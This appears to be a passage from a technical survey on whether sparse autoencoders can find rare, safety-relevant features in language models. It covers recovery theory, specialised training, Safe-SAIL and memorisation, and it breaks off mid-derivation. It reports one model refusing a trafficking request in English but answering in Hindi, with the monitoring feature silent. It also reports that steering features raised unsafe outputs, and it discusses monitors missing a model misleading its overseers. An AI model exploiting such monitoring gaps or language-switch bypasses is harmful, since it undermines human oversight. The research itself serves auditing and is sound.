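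The behaviour of the feature for security flaws favours the core hypothesis. It fires on general discussion of these flaws, on faulty code and even on pictures of people bypassing security measures, although the SAE was not trained on images. The researchers hope that if the SAE's training text includes general discussion of a danger, its features will also fire on particular instances. A rare form of deception could then activate a common feature for deception. They base this hope on a few examples and did not test it on rare behaviours.

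### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation of why dictionaries would favour common concepts. They start with a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. According to this postulate, a model has a fixed set of $M$ directions, which they call atoms, and represents every text $x$ as a sum of at most $K$ of them:

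$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$, and $z_i(x)$, which is zero for most atoms, is how strongly the atom is present. There can be far more atoms than dimensions. But the postulate also requires that different combinations of up to $K$ atoms always produce clearly different representations, so that the representation determines which atoms are present.

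If the texts are varied enough, these atoms are the only efficient way to describe them. Peng and colleagues prove that any smaller dictionary that still represents every text exactly needs at least twice as many features for some texts.

A real SAE is smaller than $M$ and only approximates the representations. The recovery principle says which atoms it will find anyway. Let $p_i$ be an atom's prevalence, meaning the share of texts in which it is present, and number the atoms from the most prevalent to the least. The tail mass beyond $m$ is the total prevalence of all the atoms after the first $m$:

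$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

For any required accuracy there is a constant $C$, the same for all dictionary sizes, such that a well-trained dictionary with $m$ features recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \geq C \cdot T(m).$$

To recover an atom, the dictionary must contain a feature with nearly the same direction and a feature that fires on nearly the same texts. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so it recovers atoms further down the ranking.

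The rough argument for this starts with a dictionary whose $m$ features are the $m$ most prevalent atoms. It would err only on texts that contain other atoms, so its loss would be at most proportional to $T(m)$. The theorem applies to dictionaries whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, so their loss is also at most proportional to $T(m)$. A dictionary that represented atom $i$ badly would err on a share $p_i$ of all texts. If $p_i$ is large enough compared with $T(m)$, the loss from those errors alone would exceed that limit.

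Most of the proof shows that a dictionary can't do equally well with features that merge several atoms. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for both. The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree in a field. The theorem therefore requires that any two atoms sometimes appear apart, because no dictionary could separate two atoms that always occurred together.

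With $m$ features, the theorem guarantees recovery of far fewer than the top $m$ atoms. Suppose the prevalence of the $i$th atom is proportional to $1/i^2$. The tail mass beyond the 10,000th atom is then about equal to the prevalence of the 100th atom, since both are proportional to about 1/10,000. Even if $C$ were 1, the theorem would guarantee just the first 100 atoms in a dictionary of 10,000 features, and quadrupling the dictionary would only double that number. If prevalence falls more slowly, the guarantee is weaker still, and it nearly disappears as prevalence approaches Zipf's law. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

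### Tests of the recovery principle

The researchers checked the proofs by computer, so the main uncertainty is whether real models fit the postulate. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one called Nemotron. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which can be used to find similar texts, as in a search engine.

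If larger dictionaries recover more atoms without losing the earlier ones, many features in a small SAE should have a match in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of Gemini's features and 69% of Nemotron's had a match in all five larger sizes, using the same cosine threshold of 0.7 as the GPT-2 experiment. In the Gemini SAE with 32,768 features, only 48% persisted in this way, even though they needed matches in just two larger dictionaries. The number of persistent Gemini features still rose from about 3,000 to about 16,000. Some of the missing matches reflect seed dependence, since two Gemini SAEs with 32,768 features that differed only in seed shared just 54% of their features.

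More prevalent features were more likely to persist. In the Gemini and Nemotron SAEs with 16,384 or more features, a random persistent feature was more prevalent than a random non-persistent one between 80% and 92% of the time. Lim and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between frequency and stability across seeds, though the two studies measured different things.

The researchers also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five different, partly overlapping collections of text. Pairs of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Different collections shared at most 15% of these directions, and usually close to none.

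These results fit the recovery principle fairly well, but they come from models that do not write text or take actions. Prevalence here is also a share of whole texts rather than tokens, so the results can't confirm the numerical threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the internal activations of language models. Even there, the theory would predict only which atoms an SAE finds. Someone would still have to show that a dangerous behaviour depends on an atom below the threshold.

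### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary uses some of its extra features for new concepts and others to split old concepts into finer versions, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contained a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

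The broad feature can disappear during splitting. Peng and colleagues explain this with three atoms, for "pet", "cat" and "dog". If a dictionary has only one feature for them, the best choice is a mixture that fires on all pets. With two features, the best choices are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no single feature fires on all pets. With three, each atom can have its own feature, and the general pet feature returns.

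They found this pattern in the Gemini SAEs' features for the first letter of a word. In the SAE with 512 features, the best feature for words that begin with "a" fired on 96% of test words that begin with "ab". With 2,048 features, the best feature fired on only 24%, because a separate feature had taken over most of these words. With 131,072 features, the figure rose to 95%.

The dip went away when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features per text as the largest one. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features, and they suspect that the Sonnet dictionaries have this problem. In GPT-2, however, allowing more active features made a dictionary of fixed size less stable across seeds. The right number may therefore depend on both the model and the dictionary size, and nobody knows it in advance for a real model.

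Because of splitting, a feature that an auditor uses to detect deception in general could fail to fire on a particular kind of deception that has its own feature. A small test in *C²R* (2026) suggests that rarity does not make this worse. The test covered features for the 26 letters in Gemma-2-2B and measured how often each failed to fire because a more specific feature fired instead. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had failure rates about as low as those of common letters. But the SAE tested was trained with a method designed to reduce such failures.

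### Features that shrink or vanish

A dictionary can have the right directions and still give the wrong strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that compares an activation with each concept's direction and sets negative results to zero. It shows that this SAE is an optimal solution under certain conditions, but can still underestimate some concepts' strengths or miss them.

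In the first example, a model represents three concepts in two dimensions. The first concept has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. If the concepts' true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second and third mostly cancel out, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE then gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it misses the third concept and gives the second, which is the strongest, only a fifth of its true strength.

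No other method could recover the true strengths from this activation alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. Peng and colleagues' postulate rules out models like this, which is partly why their theory is more optimistic.

In the second example, three concepts point in directions 120 degrees apart, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so again no encoder could detect the third concept with certainty. But a better encoder could have detected the second. The recovery principle does not cover this failure either, because it assumes an ideal way of choosing which features are active, while a real SAE chooses them with only one simple layer.

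Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers all the concepts correctly when they are all extremely rare, because two concepts then almost never appear together and interfere. In the first example, when only the third concept is present, at a strength of 0.8, the SAE outputs exactly 0.8. But their theory assumes that all concepts are equally rare, so it doesn't cover a rare concept that appears among many common ones, which the SAE could still miss.

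The penalty in the original type of SAE causes a separate kind of shrinkage. Suppose one feature with a direction of length 1 represents a concept of strength $a$. Training then minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best feature activation is

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

or zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. A weak concept can therefore vanish however common it is. Templeton and colleagues believe that this shrinkage significantly harmed their own SAEs.

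### Is rarity a fixed limit?

The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that no frequency is too low in principle, since the threshold fell each time the number of live features rose. The practical limit is compute. If about 35% of features stayed alive, as in the largest Sonnet dictionary, a billion live features would require a dictionary of nearly three billion. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the amount of training text must grow in proportion. Training compute depends on the product of dictionary size and amount of text, so reaching concepts that appear once in a billion tokens would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute as the largest Sonnet dictionary did, for one layer alone. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current methods would take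 much more compute than training the model itself.

A larger dictionary might also add few features for rare concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers concepts that form curved surfaces, such as the loop of weekdays. An SAE can keep reducing its error a little by covering a common surface with more features. If this error falls slowly enough compared with the rate at which concepts become rarer, most new features will go to common surfaces and few to rare concepts. The paper leaves open whether this happens in real models. In some of its toy examples, extra features soon stopped reducing the error on a surface, which would leave more of them for other concepts.

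More data can improve a dictionary in ways that the usual tests miss. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of features strictly matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. The study did not separate rare features from common ones, so we don't know how much matching improved for the rarest.

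How rare a concept can be and still get its own feature depends on the training method as well as the dictionary size. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a test on synthetic data with 16,384 known features and a dictionary of the same size. Methods that keep features from going dead improved recovery even among the rarest fifth of the known features. Because the data were synthetic, we can't infer from this test how far the threshold would move in a real model.

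For most concepts that worry safety researchers, whether a rare one gets its own feature seems to depend on scale, data and training, but the rarest need so much computing that general-purpose dictionaries are a poor way to find them. An auditor looking for a particular danger could try adding text about it to the SAE's training data, which would take far less than a 7,000-fold increase in computing. Whether that works depends partly on whether the SAE's training data or the model's sets the threshold, which the Sonnet study could not settle.

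## Autoencoders trained specially for rare concepts

An auditor can train a smaller dictionary on text about a particular danger instead of building an enormous general one. Muhamed and colleagues developed a method for this, and they state the tail hypothesis outright. They write in a NeurIPS abstract that general SAEs often struggle to capture "rare, yet crucial, features, especially those relevant to safety". The abstract they published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, lacks the last five words, but the claim is still in the paper itself.

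The experiments test whether an SAE can be made to learn rarer concepts, using physics papers, toxic text, children's stories and short biographies. None of them checks whether a dangerous behaviour depends on a rare feature, so the connection to safety is an assumption.

### Choosing the text

The method starts with an existing general SAE and a small sample of text on the chosen subject, called the seed. For physics, the seed was about 9,200 tokens from physics papers. The researchers searched OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, for similar text and kept 13.9 million tokens. They then trained the general SAE a little further on this text. The SAE had 16,384 features and was made for Google's Gemma 2B.

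They compared several search methods. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the seed. Dense retrieval ranks them by how close their embeddings are to the seed's. A third method, TracIn, reorders the results of either search by estimating how much training on each document would reduce the SAE's loss on the seed.

The researchers tested each SAE by replacing Gemma's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well Gemma still predicted physics text. Every specialised SAE did better than an SAE given further training on all of OpenWebText. Dense retrieval beat keyword search, which did especially badly when the test text was physics questions and answers instead of papers. TracIn added little to dense retrieval.

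An invented example shows why retrieval might produce features for rarer concepts. Suppose a concept appears 1,000 times in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, or once in 10 million tokens. If a search retrieves 14 million tokens that include half of those mentions, the concept appears once in 28,000 tokens of the retrieved text. The frequency threshold estimated from Claude 3 Sonnet would be about one in 16,000 for a dictionary of this size, so the search has moved the concept from far below the threshold to near it.

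### Tilting the loss

Even within physics text, some concepts are much rarer than others, and ordinary training still favours the common ones because it minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average with

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i} \right).$$

Here $L_i$ is the SAE's usual loss on input $i$, $N$ is the number of inputs in the batch, and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Differentiating it shows how strongly each input pulls on the SAE during training. The weight of input $i$ is

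$$\frac{e^{t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{t L_j}}.$$

Take three inputs with losses of 1, 2 and 3:

| Tilt | Weight of loss 1 | Weight of loss 2 | Weight of loss 3 | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 2.31 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 2.78 |

With a tilt of 5, training gives almost no weight to the two inputs that the SAE reconstructs better. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion. At 500, an input whose loss is 0.01 below the highest in the batch gets less than 1% of the weight of the worst-reconstructed input, so each training step mostly goes toward improving that worst reconstruction.

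They tested this first on a model with one million parameters that writes simple children's stories, using an SAE with only 64 features. Tilting lowered the error on rare tokens and the largest error overall, but slightly raised the average error. Some features became very broad, such as one for children's stories in general, and others very narrow, such as one for the word "an" when it introduces something new.

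### Did the SAEs learn rarer concepts?

The researchers tested whether the physics SAEs covered rare terms by listing the ten tokens that each feature's direction most strongly promotes in Gemma's output. They counted a token as covered if it appeared on at least one list. The SAE trained on dense-retrieval results covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens than the one given more training on all of OpenWebText, and many of these tokens were physics terms. The results were similar for toxic text, even though the seed had only about 4,000 tokens.

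The gain suggests that a concept lacks a feature at least partly because it is rare in the SAE's training data, a question the Sonnet study left open. Gemma stayed the same throughout, and its general SAE had already trained on OpenWebText, so the search changed only the mix of text.

But the test counts tokens, and a token can be on a feature's list of ten without being what the feature is about. The evidence for tilting is weaker still. The researchers scaled each SAE's coverage to total 1, so their results show that tilted SAEs devote a larger share of their coverage to rare tokens, but not that they cover more rare tokens. They averaged their prediction results over three training seeds but didn't report whether the new features reappear across seeds. A specialised SAE's features for rare concepts could therefore be just as unstable as those in the tail of a general SAE.

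Explanations of the tilted SAE's features predicted activations better than explanations of the other two SAEs' features did. Without tilting, specialised features were no easier to explain than general ones. Muhamed and colleagues describe a trade-off in which tilting covers more concepts with coarser features but gives less precise control.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that tilting makes features more interpretable, and say this matters for safety audits. The argument is based on the number of bits needed to record which features fire. Their example has 900 common inputs and 100 rare ones. Tilting raises the chance that a feature fires on a common input from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers it on a rare input from 0.5 to 0.1. They calculate that this saves about 25 bits per feature. However, they calculate that each common input needs 0.031 extra bits, while their entropy formula gives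 0.060. With the correct figure, tilting adds about 1 bit per feature, so the example does not support the argument.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs trained only on medical text. Their features were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features in Gemma Scope, a set of general SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. The paper concludes that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain needs, because so little of the variance in the activations remains unexplained. But low unexplained variance doesn't show that an SAE has learned the rarest concepts, since they contribute almost nothing to the variance even when the SAE misses them.

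### Removing gender from a classifier

The main result of Muhamed and colleagues is a 12.5-point gain in accuracy on the Bias in Bios task. A classifier uses the small model Pythia-70M's activations on a short biography to predict whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier learns to rely on gender. The test data contain equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The unedited classifier was right only 24.4% of the time on the group it handled worst.

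The researchers then switched off up to 200 SAE features, choosing those through which gender most affected the classifier. They compared general SAEs with specialised ones, which they had trained further on 8 million tokens retrieved with just five biographies as the seed. They also repeated the test after cutting the general SAEs from 32,768 features to 4,096. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, before and after retraining the classifier on the original biased data with the features still off.

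| SAEs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 features | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 features | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, 4,096 features | 78.8% | 88.5% |

After retraining, the gain shrinks from 12.5 points to half a point with full-size dictionaries but remains above 31 points with the small ones. Specialised training therefore helps most when the general dictionary is too small for the subject, as one would expect if an SAE's limited features go to common material.

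However, gender is not a rare concept. Many of the features that became active after specialised training detect pronouns and names, which are very common in English text. The researchers also used labels from the balanced data to choose which features to remove, but an auditor looking for an unfamiliar problem would not have such labels. The SAEs in this test were trained without tilting, so the result is not evidence for tilting. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions more generally that features useful in a classifier don't necessarily show what the original model computes.

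### Safe-SAIL and its 1,758 features

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied specialised training to harmful content. They trained SAEs on activations from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, using questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

Explaining every feature of every SAE would have cost too much, so they needed a quick way to choose the best SAE. They took 10,000 questions and other user inputs on these subjects and had a language model remove the sensitive concept from each one, changing as little else as possible. In one description of a shooting game, for example, "terrorist organizations" became "enemy forces". For each SAE, they counted the features that fired on the original but not on the rewritten version in more than a quarter of the pairs.

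The number of active features per token made a large difference. These results are for SAEs on the output of one block in layer 17:

| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Features above the one-quarter mark | Safety-related features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

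The SAE with the best reconstruction had no safety-related features. The activations have only 2,048 dimensions, so training puts little pressure on an SAE that can use 2,000 features at once to learn specific ones. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would have selected the least useful one for finding safety-related features.

The last column comes from a separate filter, which used a benchmark of more than 70 named risk categories. To pass, a feature had to fire on more than 20% of the inputs in a category, and more than 75% of the inputs it fired on had to contain the concept. A reasoning model then read examples at different activation strengths and wrote an explanation of each feature. Another model used the explanation to predict which parts of a text would activate the feature, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Splitting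 each text into eight segments, instead of predicting every token, cut the cost of scoring by about 55%. With the best explainer, the average score was 0.33, and about a fifth of the explanations scored 0.2 or less.

The final database has 1,758 features, which shows that a small model has many distinguishable directions for these subjects, but this count doesn't measure coverage. To measure that, we would need a list of dangerous concepts and the share of them that have a feature, like the 60% figure for London boroughs. The database also draws on several layers, so one concept can account for many features. And since Weng and colleagues did not train a comparable SAE on general text, we can't tell how many of the features are due to the specialised data.

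The filter also tends to exclude features for rare concepts. A feature for one obscure explosive would fail if fewer than a fifth of the inputs in its category mentioned that explosive, even if the feature detected it reliably. The 1,758 features therefore represent concepts that are relatively common within their subjects.

In one of the paper's experiments, Weng and colleagues asked Qwen about 20 pornographic websites and tracked three features that respond to such sites. The features were barely active for OnlyFans, even though the model confidently identified it as an adult site. Either other features carried this knowledge or the model associates the site only weakly with explicit content.

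Another example suggests that general features for a danger don't always fire on unusual instances of it. Given a request about child trafficking, Qwen refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi. A feature for sexual exploitation and trafficking was strongly active in English but inactive in Hindi. This is only one prompt, but a monitor that relied on that feature would have missed the Hindi request.

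Some of the features affect behaviour. Amplifying a profanity feature raised the rate of unsafe responses to abusive English prompts from zero to 84%, with a moderate loss of general ability. Amplifying a pornography feature raised the unsafe rate from 22% to 74%, but the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from about 50% to 28%, close to guessing. Weng and colleagues amplified only a few features, and they list deceptive alignment and self-replication among the subjects their database does not cover.

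### Measuring coverage against human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a benchmark from June 2026, supplies the list of concepts that Safe-SAIL lacks, though for image models. It uses photographs that people have labelled with 312 attributes of birds or 80 kinds of object. For each label, the benchmark finds the feature whose activity best matches it, then adds up to two more to cover images the first one missed. A second test edits a photograph to change one attribute, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checks whether the matched features respond.

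Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did, but every type of SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same representations. So the image model represented many of the attributes more clearly than the SAE features did. For one type of SAE, features from larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better but responded worse to the edits, which suggests that some of the extra matches were coincidental.

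The rare attribute, purple underparts, had no feature of its own, and none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the closest-matching features showed purple underparts. But that SAE had only 256 features for 312 labelled attributes, and the benchmark results do not show how matching varies with frequency across all the attributes. The benchmark also cannot measure coverage of unlabelled concepts.

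### Someone has to name the danger first

All these methods need a person to choose the subject, through a seed for Muhamed and colleagues, categories of risk for Weng and colleagues, and labels for the benchmark. A specialised SAE requires less of the auditor than a linear probe does, because the auditor names only a broad subject and may then discover unexpected features within it. Five biographies were enough in the gender experiment. But Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative seed could lead the SAE to miss relevant concepts.

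It can be hard to choose a seed for a concept like deception. A search for text about deception would mostly return stories and news reports about people deceiving one another. Features learned from this text might not fire when a model misleads its overseers, and nobody has tested this with a specialised SAE. Researchers also can't choose a seed for a danger that nobody has thought of.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) come closest to a reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Their group includes all three people who proposed the recovery principle. They accept that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known in advance. In one set of 113 classification tasks, for example, classifiers that used SAE features did not beat those that used the model's activations directly. But SAEs can help researchers find concepts that nobody has specified,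 which probes cannot do, because an SAE produces a list of concepts that can be searched for anything related to an outcome. One such search, on data about which chatbot responses people preferred, showed that they often preferred toxic ones.

This is a good argument for using SAEs in audits, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare dangers. The search worked because the data recorded which response people had chosen, but an auditor may have no record of the harmful outcome. A search also cannot find a concept for which the SAE has no feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not discuss rare features, and the general SAEs best suited to an open-ended search are the most likely to lack them.

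Tilting could help because, like outlier detection, which looks for unusual activations, it can be applied to general text without anyone naming a subject. Muhamed and colleagues tried this only with the 64-feature SAE for children's stories, since training a large general SAE from scratch takes a lot of compute. Tilting also targets inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and these need not contain rare concepts. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) found that the nonlinear part of an SAE's error, which a linear function of the activation cannot predict, contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part. Much of a tilted SAE's training could therefore go towards errors that no new feature would fix.

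## Memorised training examples

Rarity in the training text affects the model as well as the dictionaries researchers train on it. A model can learn grammar from billions of overlapping sentences, but an obscure fact may appear in only one or two documents. The model can answer a question about that fact only if it has stored what those documents said.

### Why learning can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner often has to memorise rare cases to be as accurate as possible. Feldman considers classification, such as labelling photographs, and treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so some appear exactly once among the $n$ training examples. If the other examples don't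 reveal the right label for such a subpopulation, the learner can get it right only by memorising the label of its one example.

If the subpopulation's true frequency is around $1/n$, memorising the example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation and lowers the overall error by about $1/n$. If the example is an outlier that will hardly ever occur again, memorising it gains almost nothing. But the learner has seen only one example in either case, which isn't enough to distinguish the two, so it has to memorise the outliers too, and even some mislabelled examples.

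Feldman's main theorem puts a price on not doing so:

$$\text{error} \geq \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{one-off examples the learner gets wrong}]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman computes $\tau_1$ for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law. Each one-off example the learner gets wrong then adds about $0.47/n$ to its error, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses their labels gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which puts its error about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9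 × 0.47) above the lowest possible.

To say what counts as memorising, Feldman compares training with and without the example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained on all the data}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If a model labels a photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 20% of runs that leave it out, the photograph's memorisation value is the difference, 0.75. For a typical photograph, the figures might be 99% and 98%, giving a value of 0.01, because the model can learn to label it from similar photographs.

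The theorem assumes that the rest of the data helps little with the one-off examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes later theoretical work that uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion, but describes the extent to which such results apply to typical datasets as unclear.

### The Feldman–Zhang experiment

Leaving out each of 50,000 examples in turn, with enough repeats to average away the randomness, would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used far fewer. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on each of two smaller datasets, giving each model a random 70% of the training images. Each image was therefore left out of about 30% of the training runs. Comparing the models trained with an image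 to those trained without it gives an estimate of its memorisation value and its influence on every test image.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. As a group, the memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though they included mislabelled images and outliers.

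The theory also predicts that many memorised images each help the model classify a few particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised the model's chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
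|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 percentage points, and those 888 images accounted for 2.38 of them, so removing the memorised images had almost no effect on the other test images.

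Part of this benefit is an artefact of data collection. When one image raised accuracy on another by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in photographs from different sources.

Memorised examples are in the "tail" in the sense that they are rare, but which examples a model memorises is quite reproducible. Two independent repeats on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each, selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each set were also in the other. Networks with different architectures also memorised similar sets, especially when their accuracy was similar. Reproducibility across trained models is a more demanding test than retraining an SAE on one model, but these results show only that the models stored the same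 examples, not that they stored them in the same way.

Feldman and Zhang also asked where in the network memorisation happens. They trained one network on all the data, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch on random subsets. Only 38 images had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. So a memorised image's activation already resembles those of other images in its class by the time it reaches the last layer. An SAE trained on a layer this late might find a feature for the class but none specific to the memorised image.

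The work described above is all on images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) is, by its own account, the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks. It measured memorisation with influence functions, which don't require thousands of training runs.

### From robust statistics to neural networks

An influence function is a formula for how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few odd data points can't ruin, where Frank Hampel developed it in 1974. Take a statistic $T$ computed from a distribution $F$, and mix in a small share $\epsilon$ of a single point $z$. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which the statistic moves:

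$$\text{IF}(z) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon\,\delta_z\big) - T(F)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\delta_z$ is the distribution that puts all its weight on $z$. If $T$ is the mean $\mu$, the mixture has mean $(1-\epsilon)\mu + \epsilon z$, so the influence is $z - \mu$, which grows without limit as $z$ moves away from the other data. The influence of one point on the median stays bounded, so the median is more robust than the mean.

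The parameters of a fitted model are also a statistic, namely the values $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $J(\theta)$. At the minimum the gradient of $J$, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero. After mixing in $z$, the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfies

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0,$$

where $L(z, \theta)$ is the loss on $z$. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

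$$-\nabla J(\theta^*) + H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0.$$

The first term is zero because $\theta^*$ is the minimum. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

One usually wants the effect on some output, such as the loss on a query $q$. By the chain rule, that is

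$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = -\nabla L(q, \theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Koh and Liang brought this form to deep learning in 2017, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) recount in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The gradient on the right gives the direction in which $z$ pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the loss on the other examples curves less. The gradient on the left converts that change into an effect on the query's loss. Removing one of $N$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in the query's loss is $-\mathcal{I}(z,q)/N$.

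### An unusual point in a one-parameter model

Consider the model $y = \theta x$, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(y - \theta x)^2$ on each point. Nine of the ten training points are at $x = 1$, $y = 2$, and the tenth is at $x = 3$, $y = 3$. The best fit is

$$\theta^* = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{18 + 9}{9 + 9} = 1.5.$$

The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 1.8. The gradient of the loss on a point is $-(y - \theta x)x$, so the estimated change in $\theta$ from removing the point is that gradient divided by $10 \times 1.8 = 18$. Refitting exactly without the point would check this estimate.

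| Point removed | Gradient | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary point (1, 2) | −0.5 | −0.028 | −0.029 |
| The unusual point (3, 3) | 4.5 | +0.25 | +0.50 |

The unusual point has nine times the estimated influence of an ordinary one, and its true effect is twice the estimate. The formula underestimates the effect because it keeps the curvature fixed, but removing the unusual point halves it. If a point supplies a share $h$ of the total curvature, the true change is the estimate divided by $1 - h$. For an ordinary point, $h$ is 1/18 and the error is small. As $h$ approaches 1, the true change grows without limit relative to the estimate, so the formula is least accurate for a point that determines a parameter almost alone.

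### Directions that few examples constrain

A neural network has many parameters, but one can break its Hessian into separate directions $v_k$, the eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, the curvature of the average loss along it. The influence then splits into a sum:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = -\sum_k \frac{\big(v_k \cdot \nabla L(q)\big)\,\big(v_k \cdot \nabla L(z)\big)}{\lambda_k}$$

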